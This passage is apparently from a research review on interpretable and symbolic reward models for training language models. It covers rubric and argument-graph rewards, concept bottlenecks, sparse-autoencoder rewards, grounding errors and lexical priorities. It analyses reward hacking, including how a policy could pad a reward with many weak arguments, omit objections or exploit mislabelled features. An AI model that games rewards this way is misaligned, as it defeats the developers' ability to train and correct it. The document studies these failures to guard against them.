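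The protections lowered the error rate and barely changed accuracy on normal answers. But the full method still gave credit in nearly a fifth of the cases designed to fool it, and a policy in training is rewarded each time it comes across such a case. Image questions also suit the approach, because about 61% of the criteria used to train the scoring model were checkable. A rubric for a tactful email to a professor would have far fewer checkable criteria.

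Yang and colleagues suggest a less resource-intensive remedy: ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time, while a generally better answer scores well on almost any selection. With about half the criteria removed, the stronger model's average score late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The remedy slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy.

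Another method gives more weight to the criteria on which the sampled answers differ, which are the most informative. In medicine it scored 27.0%, below the 28.2% of ordinary training, possibly because it concentrates the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

Removing criteria at random cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, and describes this as a complement to methods that act during training.

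### Many weak arguments

These experiments used rubrics, but an argument-based reward has the same two weaknesses. The model that supplies the base scores can overrate an argument, just as a verifier can wrongly credit a criterion. An omitted objection has no effect on the result, like a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. If the policy wrote the arguments about its own answers, it would have an incentive to omit objections.

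The advantage that DF-QuAD gives to replies with more supporting arguments makes matters worse, because the arguments need not be good. No published experiment demonstrates this, but it follows from the arithmetic. Take the claim that a reply serves the user well, with a base score of 0.5 and no objections. One good supporting argument with a strength of 0.8 lifts the claim to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

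Ten poor arguments with a strength of 0.2 have a combined support of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89, and lift the claim to

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.89 ≈ 0.95

The reply with ten poor arguments therefore gets a higher reward than the reply with one good one, and eight poor arguments would have been enough. Poor arguments can also cancel a serious objection. An objection with a strength of 0.9 would lower a claim with no support to 0.05, but if the ten poor arguments support the claim, it stays at almost exactly 0.5.

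Other formulas do not necessarily help. Quadratic energy, the alternative that Han and colleagues describe, adds up the strengths of the supporters before converting the total. One supporter at 0.8 lifts the claim to about 0.70 and ten at 0.2 lift it to 0.90, so padding has an even larger advantage over a single strong supporter.

Adding up weak arguments is reasonable when they are independent, as with ten small pieces of evidence from different sources, but neither formula accounts for whether they are. If a policy learns to make one minor point in ten ways, each version counts as new support. The base-score model of Freedman and colleagues would not detect the repetition, because it scores one argument at a time. Their extra loss for paraphrases would not help either, since it gives all versions the same score and lets each count in full.

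A designer could count only the strongest supporter. Ten arguments at 0.2 would then lift the claim to just 0.6, but ten independent pieces of evidence would count no more than one. It might be better to group arguments that make the same point and count each group once. Yang and colleagues do something similar with rubrics. They found that removing similar criteria together worked better than removing criteria one by one, because a near-duplicate left in place could keep rewarding the same trick. An argument graph can also include an objection that a point repeats an earlier one. All these repairs depend on a model that recognises repetition, and a policy could learn to disguise it.

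Nobody appears to have tested an argument-based reward under heavy optimisation. AJAR's experiments could not have revealed hacking, because the judges that set the rewards also gave the final scores. Inference-time argumentation comes closer to such a test because it trains a language model on a DF-QuAD reward. But that reward depends on known labels, so padding the case for a false claim lowers it. Padding would not lower a reward based only on the claim's strength. Freedman and colleagues measured accuracy after training but did not track whether the reward and the quality of the arguments diverged. A proper test would train a policy on argument strength well past the point where a learned reward model starts to fail, and have judges who never see the graph grade the policy's answers throughout training.

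## Do the stated reasons really set the reward?

A developer can close a loophole by editing a criterion or an argument only if the reward depends on it. An explanation is faithful if it states what determined the output, even if the reward is a bad one. For example, if a reward model gives higher scores to long answers because they are long, an explanation that gives length as the reason is faithful.

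Some reward models compute the score from the stated reasons, as an argument graph does. Their explanations are false if the number attached to a reason depends on something other than what the reason's name describes. Researchers can also look inside a trained network and label patterns in its activity. Explanations based on these labels are false if a pattern appears where its label doesn't apply, or if changing the pattern doesn't change the reward. Finally, a language model can explain a score that another network has already produced. This explanation is false if changing the answer in the respect it mentions doesn't change the score as expected.

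The same test suits all of them: delete or correct a stated reason, and see whether the reward changes accordingly.

### Rewards in the form of a tree

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) replaced the neural reward model with a decision tree. Each branch compares one measurement, such as the distance to a goal, with a threshold. Every step of behaviour that reaches the same leaf, or endpoint of the tree, earns the same reward.

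To learn the tree, a program first estimates a total value for each trajectory from the preference labels. It divides this total evenly among the trajectory's steps and gives each leaf the average value of the steps that fall into it. For example, if one trajectory of 20 steps has an estimated total of 40 and another has a total of 0, their steps have values of 2 and 0 respectively. A leaf with three steps from the first and one from the second then assigns a reward of 1.5. The program adds the branches that most improve the fit, then prunes those that contribute little.

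Bewley and Lecue collected labels from 62 people for four simulated tasks. With about 600 labels per task, policies learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pole but failed at two navigation tasks. In one of these, a car often drove straight ahead regardless of where the goal was. The tree accurately showed that the reward was at fault, since it penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor. The car always started facing right, and most of the trajectories that reached the goal had gone straight ahead, so spreading the credit evenly rewarded staying in the corridor as well as reaching the goal.

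Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, then turned to simulated aircraft, learning rewards for flying them from 1,000 preferences supplied by a program. They measured how much worse the aircraft were flown with a learned reward than with the true one, on a scale where a 100% loss means flying at random. The median loss on the three tasks was 12%, 4% and 5% with trees and almost nothing with neural reward models.

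In return, the researchers could trace rewards back to individual labels. One tree with 17 leaves gave a low reward for flying below an altitude of 50. This leaf held 30 time steps from four trajectories. In 49 comparisons, one trajectory had visited this leaf and the other had visited its neighbour, and the trajectory that avoided the low-altitude leaf was always preferred. Another leaf rewarded the aircraft for being far from the plane it was meant to follow. It held a single time step, which got credit for being part of one of the best trajectories in the dataset.

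Trees pass the deletion test exactly, because changing the reward in a leaf changes it for every step that reaches that leaf and for no others. Correcting a preference label has less predictable effects, because the program regrows the whole tree after each update. The names are also reliable here because the simulator reports altitude directly, whereas no instrument measures the politeness of an email.

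### Named concepts and what leaks into them

For text, a neural network has to supply the measurements. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. One network scores the answer on each concept. Another reads the prompt and sets the weights:

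reward = w1 × c1 + … + w10 × c10

The answer can affect the reward only through its ten concept scores, which is why this design is called a concept bottleneck. If readability has a weight of 2 and someone lowers an answer's readability score from 0.8 to 0.5, the reward must fall by 0.6. But the network that set the weight to 2 doesn't output a reason for that value.

GPT-4o supplied the concept labels by comparing pairs of answers on each concept. Laguna and colleagues then built the preference labels as a weighted sum of these ten judgments, so nothing outside the ten concepts could influence a preference. Human preferences may depend on other things. In the main experiment, asking for the most informative concept labels improved concept accuracy faster than asking for random ones, while accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. Since a model can predict preferences about as well with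 less accurate concepts, good predictions don't show that the concepts measure what they are named for. Laguna and colleagues report no test in which a person corrects a concept.

Such a correction can go wrong because of leakage, where a concept's score carries information its name does not suggest. Suppose a model gives every rude reply a politeness score below 0.5, long polite replies 0.9, and short polite replies 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 separates polite replies from rude ones perfectly, but the score also encodes length. If someone corrects both the 0.9 and the 0.7 to 1, the score no longer distinguishes long polite replies from short ones, a difference unrelated to politeness.

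*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts that a biopsy can show, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Because spread is not one of the concepts, training can encode it in the number for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the information about spread is lost.

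They demonstrated the problem with pairs of classifiers that had almost identical accuracy. The two models in one pair, trained on images of simple shapes, differed only in how much weight training had put on getting the concepts right. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the final task. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as those values allow, while the other fell 67 percentage points short.

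Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by how much more information a predicted concept carries about the final label than its true value does. But a low score does not prove that the model uses its concepts. One design tested in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored close to zero because it predicted the label from the image without using its concepts.

One remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1, which leaves little room for extra information to leak through. This lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having in that case. On a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage got 47.6% of the species right, while one with 500 additional unnamed channels got 73.3%. The second model also responded well to corrections,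 because its training included cases with the true concept values filled in.

This defence is weaker for a reward model, because a policy trains on the reward and learns whatever raises it, including through the unnamed channels, whereas birds do not adapt their plumage to exploit them. Leakage is also more likely with real human preferences than in Laguna and colleagues' experiment, where the ten concepts were complete by design.

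Adding named features without a bottleneck gives even less assurance. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) combines length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt with an unrestricted score computed from the text. This raised ROC-AUC, a ranking measure on which chance is 0.5, from below 0.74 to up to 0.84. But deleting the length feature would not stop the reward from depending on length, because the text score can still reflect it.

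### Features found inside the network

Laguna and colleagues chose their concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead finds patterns in a trained network, which are named afterwards. Language models represent text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and each number usually contributes to many unrelated meanings. The autoencoder learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large set. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable thing.

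Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called SARM on this idea in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million passages of general text. They then discarded the layers above the middle one and froze the part of the autoencoder that extracts the features. Next, they trained the layers below the autoencoder and one weight per feature on about 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is the sum of each feature's activity times its weight. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer.

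GPT-4o named the features by reading passages that activate them. The feature "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, and "ethical considerations" has a positive one. The names do not always fit. One of the three passages printed for "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that invites further questions. A policy might get some of the reward for "ethical considerations" by ending every answer with such a line.

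The largest SARM model scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, slightly above GPT-4.1 at 72.3%. With a randomly initialised layer in place of the pretrained one, the score fell to 68.4%, so the features helped. But newer scalar models do much better. Without the ties category, SARM scores 72.4%, compared with the 84.3% that Sun and colleagues found for Skywork-V2.

To test whether they could steer the reward, Zhang and colleagues took the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and barely changed for everything else. Part of this result is guaranteed, because changing a weight can't affect answers on which the feature is inactive. But the test also shows that this feature was active mainly on safe answers. That is encouraging, though the result covers only one feature out of 65,536, which the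 researchers had selected for its link to safety.

Features that predict preferences well are not always ones a person would give as reasons. In *SparseRM* (2025), another reward model built from sparse features, only four of the ten most important features for judging truthfulness concern whether a statement is correct. Others respond to joking or concluding remarks.

Researchers can also suppress features inside an ordinary reward model, as *SteerRM* (2026) does with features linked to formatting. Side effects are then harder to rule out because more layers come after the suppressed features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measured 300 features in each of four language models and found that strengthening a feature can push the output in different directions depending on the context and disturb unrelated features. SARM avoids this problem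 because its features feed only into a sum.

A different weakness lies in the layers below the features. The autoencoder learned its features from the original language model, but preference training then changed the layers that feed into it. Nothing in that training ensures that each feature keeps a single meaning, so information can leak into features just as it leaks into concepts.

### Explanations written afterwards

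Deleting a sentence from an explanation written after the reward is calculated has no effect on the reward. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by editing the answers instead. A language model called the explainer reads two answers that a reward model has scored and lists behaviours that might account for the gap, such as answering the question before giving background. A second language model adds a listed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the reward rises after the addition and falls after the removal.

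He and colleagues also use the test to train the explainer. The explainer first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of answers. It then proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and they train it with DPO to favour those that pass both edits.

The table shows how many explanations passed both edits on 300 new pairs, with the small model Qwen3-4B as the explainer. The older method in the comparison picks from a fixed list of attributes, such as clarity.

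| Reward model explained | Fixed list of attributes | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly improves the explanations, but more than half still fail. The standard is low, because a change of any size in the right direction counts. If each edit moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass. He et al. do not report how often deliberately irrelevant explanations pass.

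The explanations were much better at predicting verdicts. A judge model given one explanation and both answers correctly identified which answer had the higher FsfairX reward 92% of the time. An explanation can therefore point to a real difference between two answers, and match the verdict, without naming what caused the verdict.

Some edits change more than they should. In one example, the suggested behaviour was asking the user which type of wave they meant, but the edit also removed an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. That removal may explain part of the rise in reward from −4.2 to −1.7. Such cases are probably not typical, since two judge models gave the edits average marks above 9 out of 10 for making the intended change and little else.

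An explanation can also be right about why a model gave a reward when the reward itself is plainly wrong. For the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1, one answer worked through the steps and arrived at 24, and another just gave 4. The reward model preferred the worked answer, and removing the steps cut its reward from 4.8 to 1.2. This supports the explanation that the model rewards step-by-step solutions, which is useful for a developer to know.

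Developers have to retrain the reward model to act on what they learn. He and colleagues looked for behaviours that had led a reward model to disagree with people, such as padding and overconfident wording. They wrote these behaviours into rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. For RM-Mistral-7B, accuracy on a benchmark for reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting these behaviours added only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. The researchers did not repeat the edits after training to see whether padding still raised the reward.

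### Deleting or correcting a reason

| Reward | What a person can change | Effect on the reward | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree over measured quantities | A leaf's reward | Exactly as stated | The labels may have credited the wrong behaviour |
| Concept bottleneck | A concept's score or weight | Exactly as stated | The score may contain more than its name suggests |
| SARM | A feature's weight | Exactly as stated | The name may not fit, or the feature may have several meanings |
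| Ordinary reward model with RewardExplainer | The answer itself | As predicted for both edits in 41–48% of cases | The edit may have changed something else |

When a formula computes the reward from stated reasons, the reward is faithful to those reasons by construction. Anyone can redo the sum from the concept scores and weights and get the same reward. But this guarantee does not cover the networks that produced the scores and weights. Only the trees avoid this limit, because their inputs are measurements.

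Argument graphs have the same weakness as concept bottlenecks when a neural network supplies the base scores. In inference-time argumentation, these scores became a poorer guide to argument quality during training. An exact last step is still useful, and a generative judge's written reasoning doesn't have one.

Edits like those in RewardExplainer could help check the inputs. A developer could make a reply longer but no more polite and see whether its politeness score stays the same. Making the reply more polite at the same length should raise the score. Neither Laguna and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a test. The test would have to include replies from a policy already trained on the reward, because a score that tracks politeness in ordinary replies may stop doing so once a policy has learned to raise it.

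## Can text and behaviour be translated reliably into symbols?

Before any rule or argument can apply, a system has to decide which symbols are true of a text or behaviour. Researchers call this step grounding, which is unrelated to Dung's grounded extension. AJAR's judges and the distance threshold in Ward and colleagues' maze needed only measurements, but a neural network has to judge whether a reply is polite or a message reveals a danger.

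Valid reasoning cannot correct an error made in translating text or behaviour into symbols. Suppose GRACE's therapy assistant already has a default for reporting a risk of harm, and a patient writes that they are off to the park and nobody will need to worry about them any more. If the network misses the risk, only the privacy default applies, and the assistant does not disclose the patient's location. An argument graph that used the same symbols to set rewards would reward the assistant for withholding it. Anyone who checked the record would find a valid inference and a clear reason, both based on a false premise.

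### How errors add up

Suppose a conclusion depends on five symbols, and the network gets each one right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right about 59% of the time (0.9^5). With 20 symbols, this falls to about 12%. To get all five right 90% of the time, the network would need to be about 98% accurate on each.

Errors may not be independent. The network gets all five symbols right in 90% of cases if the same difficult texts cause all the errors, but in only 50% if no two errors fall on the same text. The effect of a wrong symbol also depends on the system. In a rubric, it changes the score by the weight of one criterion. In an argument graph, it can reverse the conclusion, or change nothing if another argument already defeats the affected one.

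An accuracy of 90% is optimistic for many criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models and two classifiers with human labels. On the two test sets with yes-or-no criteria, these judges matched the human label between 70% and 81% of the time. A network that was 80% accurate on each symbol, with independent errors, would get all five symbols right only about a third of the time.

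Adding a second judge would catch few of the errors. When one of the classifiers, Jev, was most confident in a wrong verdict, the language models made the same mistake 96% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. Some of the shared errors may arise because human raters follow conventions that the written criteria don't mention.

### One rule or the whole list

A model can also interpret the same rule differently depending on which other rules are in the prompt. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the reply against only the rule on giving regulated advice, but found none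 when it checked the reply against the full list of rules.

The Princeton researchers tested six judge models on 500 conversations, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each judge answered "yes", "unsure" or "no" when asked whether a conversation broke the rules, and the researchers scored these answers as 1, ½ and 0. They asked about the full list in one request and about each rule in its own request. Breaking any rule counts as breaking the list, so the score for the list should equal the highest score for any single rule. If it didn't, they counted the judge as inconsistent on that conversation.

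The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations when given two rules, and on 40–80% when given all 57. They were almost always more lenient with the full list. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as one to be warm, but all six judges also became less likely to find a violation of a rule against pursuing goals other than those the model was given.

In one version of the test, the judge had to give a verdict on every rule and then an overall verdict, all in the same response. The overall verdict almost always followed from the individual ones. The problem was that the judges gave different verdicts on the individual rules than when they saw each one alone.

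These rules have no answer key, so the experiment cannot show which reading is right. Part of the growth with list length could come from separate checks that are too strict. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would occur 4% of the time with two rules and 68% with 57. Liao and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which judges assessed rubrics better when they took one criterion at a time. Sparrow's rule model and the base-score model in inference-time argumentation both work this way. This avoids the effect of list length but takes many more requests.

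Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** Requiring a verdict on every rule made three judges more consistent and two less consistent.
- **Training.** They trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, with GRPO. Its reward was the probability that its verdict on the list matched the one implied by the untrained model's separate verdicts. On new conversations, inconsistency fell from 71% to 38%. The judge changed 36% of its verdicts on the list but only 4% of its verdicts on individual rules.
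- **Rewriting the rules.** One program revised the list to make it less ambiguous, while another searched for conversations on which different readings still led to different verdicts. The two best revisions made the judge consistent on 18% and 21% of conversations where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on 4% where it had been consistent.

Training made the judge agree with its own earlier readings, whether or not these were correct. The rewritten lists are more interesting for symbolic approaches, because both added explicit statements of which rules take priority and when exceptions apply, so the judge no longer had to rank the rules itself. Liao and colleagues did not train a policy with any of the improved judges, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

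Different models also disagree about individual rules. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* reports a test with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. On 20 of them, the judge models disagreed in more than half of the conversations.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

The judges above received their rules in a prompt. Neuro-symbolic systems often learn grounding instead. A network assigns the symbols, a logical rule derives an answer from them, and training corrects the network when the answer is wrong. Nobody labels the symbols, which saves money but leaves their meanings unspecified.

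*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. If its network labels every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops at the right times, so no amount of data about stopping will expose the mistake. But if developers reuse the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians during one. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which a network gives the best possible answers on its training data using symbols that don't have their intended meanings.

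A later overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), illustrates the problem with handwritten digits. The network sees two images at a time and is given only their sum as a label. Suppose the training data consists of a 4 and a 5, labelled 9, and a 3 and a 2, labelled 5. The network could read the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6 and still get 9. Ten readings of the first pair and six of the second give the right sums, so 60 combinations fit the training data, and only one of them is correct.

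| What the network learns from | Readings that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 | 59 |
| The two sums and the products, 20 and 6 | 4 | 3 |
| The two sums, plus 2 + 2 = 4 and 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 | 0 |
| The two sums, plus labels for the 4 and the 2 | 1 | 0 |

The products rule out most of the shortcuts, but the network can still swap the 4 with the 5 or the 3 with the 2, because order doesn't affect sums or products. Two well-chosen extra sums, or two direct labels, rule out these swaps too.

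Marconato and colleagues prove a general formula for this count, assuming that each input has definite true symbols and that these determine the answer. Shortcuts are possible unless the correct reading is the only one that gives the right answer on every training example. Whether it is depends on the rule, the range of training examples, the training objective and the design of the network. Developers can therefore add rules, train on several tasks that share the same symbols, or label some symbols directly. They can also require the network to reconstruct the input from its symbols, which stops it from giving different inputs the same symbols but does not stop it from swapping symbols. The 2025 overview concludes that no known remedy both works and needs few labels.

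A network can also satisfy a rule without learning anything from it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes networks that meet their logical constraints trivially. For example, a network that never labels a request as harmful never breaks the rule "if a request is harmful, the reply refuses it".

These studies used labelled answers rather than human preferences, but preference labels constrain the meanings of symbols no more tightly. Suppose an argument graph gives a reply equal support for being polite and for being accurate, and the network that assigns both symbols learns only from preference labels. If the network swaps the two symbols, every reward and every loss stays the same. The mistake matters only when someone relies on the symbols' names. For example, a developer who thinks politeness counts for too much might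 lower its weight, which would actually reduce the reward for accuracy.

A score learned through a shortcut may measure something other than the concept it is named after, without carrying extra information as a score affected by leakage does. Laguna and colleagues reduced this risk by training their ten concepts on separate labels. A rubric verifier that only follows a prompt is not trained through the rule, so it makes ordinary mistakes, but training does not push it towards a shortcut.

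### Wrong symbols and changed rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers face the same problem when they change a reward after training. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) studied world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action so that an agent can plan ahead. In their version, the predicted reward depends only on a few symbols, such as the agent's coordinates, so a developer can move the goal to another room by editing the reward rule, without collecting new experience.

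The edit works only if the coordinates are right. During training, the reward depends only on whether the agent has reached the original goal, so the network can confuse all the other positions with one another and still predict the reward correctly. Labelling a few positions helps, but the network may then assign those few labels everywhere. If one of the labelled positions becomes the new goal, the agent gets a spurious reward in places far from it. Tamassia and colleagues discourage this by penalising overconfident predictions.

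They tested the edited models on navigation tasks and a box-pushing puzzle. With labels for every position, planning succeeded in 75.6% of attempts, close to the 79.3% with a perfect simulator. With labels for only a few positions, it succeeded in 69.6%. Each figure for the learned models covers 135 attempts, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Without any labels, the researchers could not rely on the symbols and had to train a new reward predictor on past experience relabelled for the new goal. They explain the danger of spurious rewards but do not report how often these occurred.

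Developers can look for some shortcuts in advance. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) combines learned grounding with a reward machine, a rule that gives rewards according to the order of events. It includes an algorithm that finds the unremovable shortcuts for a given rule.

### Translating sentences into logic

Some researchers have a language model write the formulas. *A First-Order Logic–Based Alternative to Reward Models in RLHF* (Jiang and Zhu, 2025) uses such formulas in place of a reward model. A translation model turns both the policy's answer and the answer that people preferred into first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some objects, such as "every reply contains a greeting". A program then matches the parts of the two formulas, treating terms as related if their similarity exceeds 0.6. The policy's reward is the degree to which the formulas agree.

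This reward measures resemblance to one good answer. Two replies to the professor may be equally good but have different formulas, as when one offers a new deadline and the other asks for an extension. Jiang and Zhu acknowledge that such variation limits the method. To keep training stable, they add a second term to GRPO that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. They call the result S-GRPO.

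A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on about 30,000 preference pairs concerning helpfulness and safety. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original.

| Training | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the preferred answers | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| DPO | 29% | 54% | 17% |
| S-GRPO with the logic reward | 23% | 52% | 25% |

The model trained with the logic reward lost to its untrained version slightly more often than it won. It did worse than DPO but far better than imitation, which suffered because the preferred answers in the dataset are short. Jiang and Zhu did not train a policy with an ordinary reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that the logic reward can replace one. The average reward was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.30, which suggests that the formulas seldom matched well.

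Language models are better at translating a rule than a whole answer. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a constraint in ordinary language and a list of variables with their meanings. The models wrote a logical formula for each constraint, and a program compared the combinations of values allowed by the model's formula with those allowed by an expert's. The score, F1, is 1 if the two sets are identical and falls if the model's formula allows invalid combinations or excludes valid ones.

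The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.96 on logic puzzles, 0.79 on 18 tasks from neuro-symbolic research and 0.32 on a set of harder combinatorial problems. Across all models, detailed descriptions raised the average on the 18 tasks from 0.33 to 0.46. With the most effective prompt and output format, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a usable formula for every task, and 16 of the 18 were equivalent to the expert's. Networks trained with its formulas were nearly as accurate as those trained with the expert's. Two smaller models produced no usable formula for about a third of the tasks.

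A good language model can often turn a well-explained rule into a correct formula. But Bortolotti and colleagues supplied the variables to leave grounding out of the test. A correct formula for "if the message reveals a danger, report it" does not help a network recognise when a message reveals a danger.

### Can people find the mistakes?

Supporters of symbolic methods reply that symbols do not have to be perfect, because people can correct them. Bortolotti and colleagues note that generated formulas "can be inspected and corrected", but formulas are also easy to misread, as two published examples show.

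Bortolotti and colleagues explain their method with the formula "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward", which they describe as meaning that the car *can* move forward. Taken literally, the formula means that the car must move forward at a green light when the road is clear, and it does not rule out driving through a red one. Jiang and Zhu illustrate first-order logic with the sentence "All men are mortal", but their formula reverses the arrow, so it means that everything mortal is a person. Neither slip affects an experiment, but in a system of norms, confusing "may" with "must" would turn a permission into a duty.

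In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people check formal rules. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which describes what must happen and when. They showed 62 participants a simple game of capture the flag and a rule that limited how one team could move. The participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan was possible.

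Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half the rules were valid, so a person who approved every rule would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve rules, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed the team to lose. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were often overconfident. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Presenting the rule as indented English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference, which suggests that the difficulty was in working out the rule's consequences rather than in reading the notation.

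Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied misconceptions about a related logic among people with training. It points out that software has no safeguard against a misunderstood rule and will apply it as written.

These tests were harder than most corrections to a reward would be. Reading GRACE's ranking of a risk of harm above privacy does not require imagining every possible plan, and checking whether a reply is polite requires no logic. Developers could also show reviewers particular replies that a rule would reward or penalise, instead of asking them to approve the rule in the abstract. Checking every symbol behind thousands of rewards would take too long, but reviewers could check a random sample to estimate how often the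 network is wrong. With 200 checks and an error rate of 10%, the estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

Even then, reviewers need to agree on what the symbols mean. Rao and Callison-Burch had ratings from several people for six test sets with graded criteria, such as essay quality. One person's rating matched the rounded average of the others between 51% and 73% of the time. Some mismatches were only one level apart, but they show that when one reviewer corrects the network's judgement on a symbol such as "well written", the next reviewer may change it again.

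## Should conflicting reasons be weighed or defeated?

A user asks a chatbot for a neighbour's phone number. One reply gives it and meets five helpfulness criteria, each worth 1 point, but breaks a privacy rule worth −3. Another reply refuses and scores 0. Under a weighted sum, the first reply scores 5 − 3 = 2 and ranks above the refusal. If privacy takes priority over helpfulness, the refusal ranks higher no matter how many helpfulness criteria the first reply meets.

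Many people would side with the priority here, but a strict priority also requires a refusal when the breach is trivial and the benefit is large. Suppose the neighbour is lying unconscious, and the user wants to reach the neighbour's daughter, whose office number is on a public website. Under the sum, the user gets the number, but only because the sum is 2 points in both cases.

### Why a heavy penalty is not a priority

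*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it "compensation" when easy criteria make up for a critical one. A heavier penalty can't rank the disclosing reply below the refusal under the formula that the paper describes as standard, which divides the sum by the total of the positive weights and clips the result to between 0 and 1. With a penalty of −6, the disclosing reply gets (5 − 6)/5 = −0.2, which is clipped to 0, the same score as the refusal, and a penalty of −1,000 would also produce a tie.

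Without clipping, the refusal scores higher, but the penalty can still be traded off against benefits. If a reply has a probability p of breaching privacy and the penalty is 1,000, its expected score is 5 − 1,000p, which is positive whenever the risk is below 0.5%. A strict priority would accept no added risk for any benefit.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that no finite penalty can reproduce a strict priority under uncertainty. The standard theorem for representing preferences with a single number assumes continuity, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A and B are safe replies, A is more helpful, and C is a serious breach. If avoiding C has strict priority, any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble worse than B, so no such gamble exists. Hausner proved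 in 1954 that preferences without continuity can be represented by a list of numbers compared in lexicographic (or lexical) order, where the second number matters only if the first ones are equal.

A reward of this kind could rank replies by their risk of a breach and use helpfulness only to break ties. But a neural network has to estimate the risk, and it will rarely give two replies exactly the same estimate. A reply with an estimated risk of 3.01% then loses to one with 3.00%, so helpfulness hardly ever affects the ranking.

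Developers can add a tolerance, for example by treating risks within two percentage points of each other as equal. If they apply it pair by pair, the preferences can form a cycle. Suppose replies A, B and C have risks of 3%, 1.5% and 0%, and A is the most helpful and C the least. A beats B and B beats C on helpfulness, but C beats A on risk.

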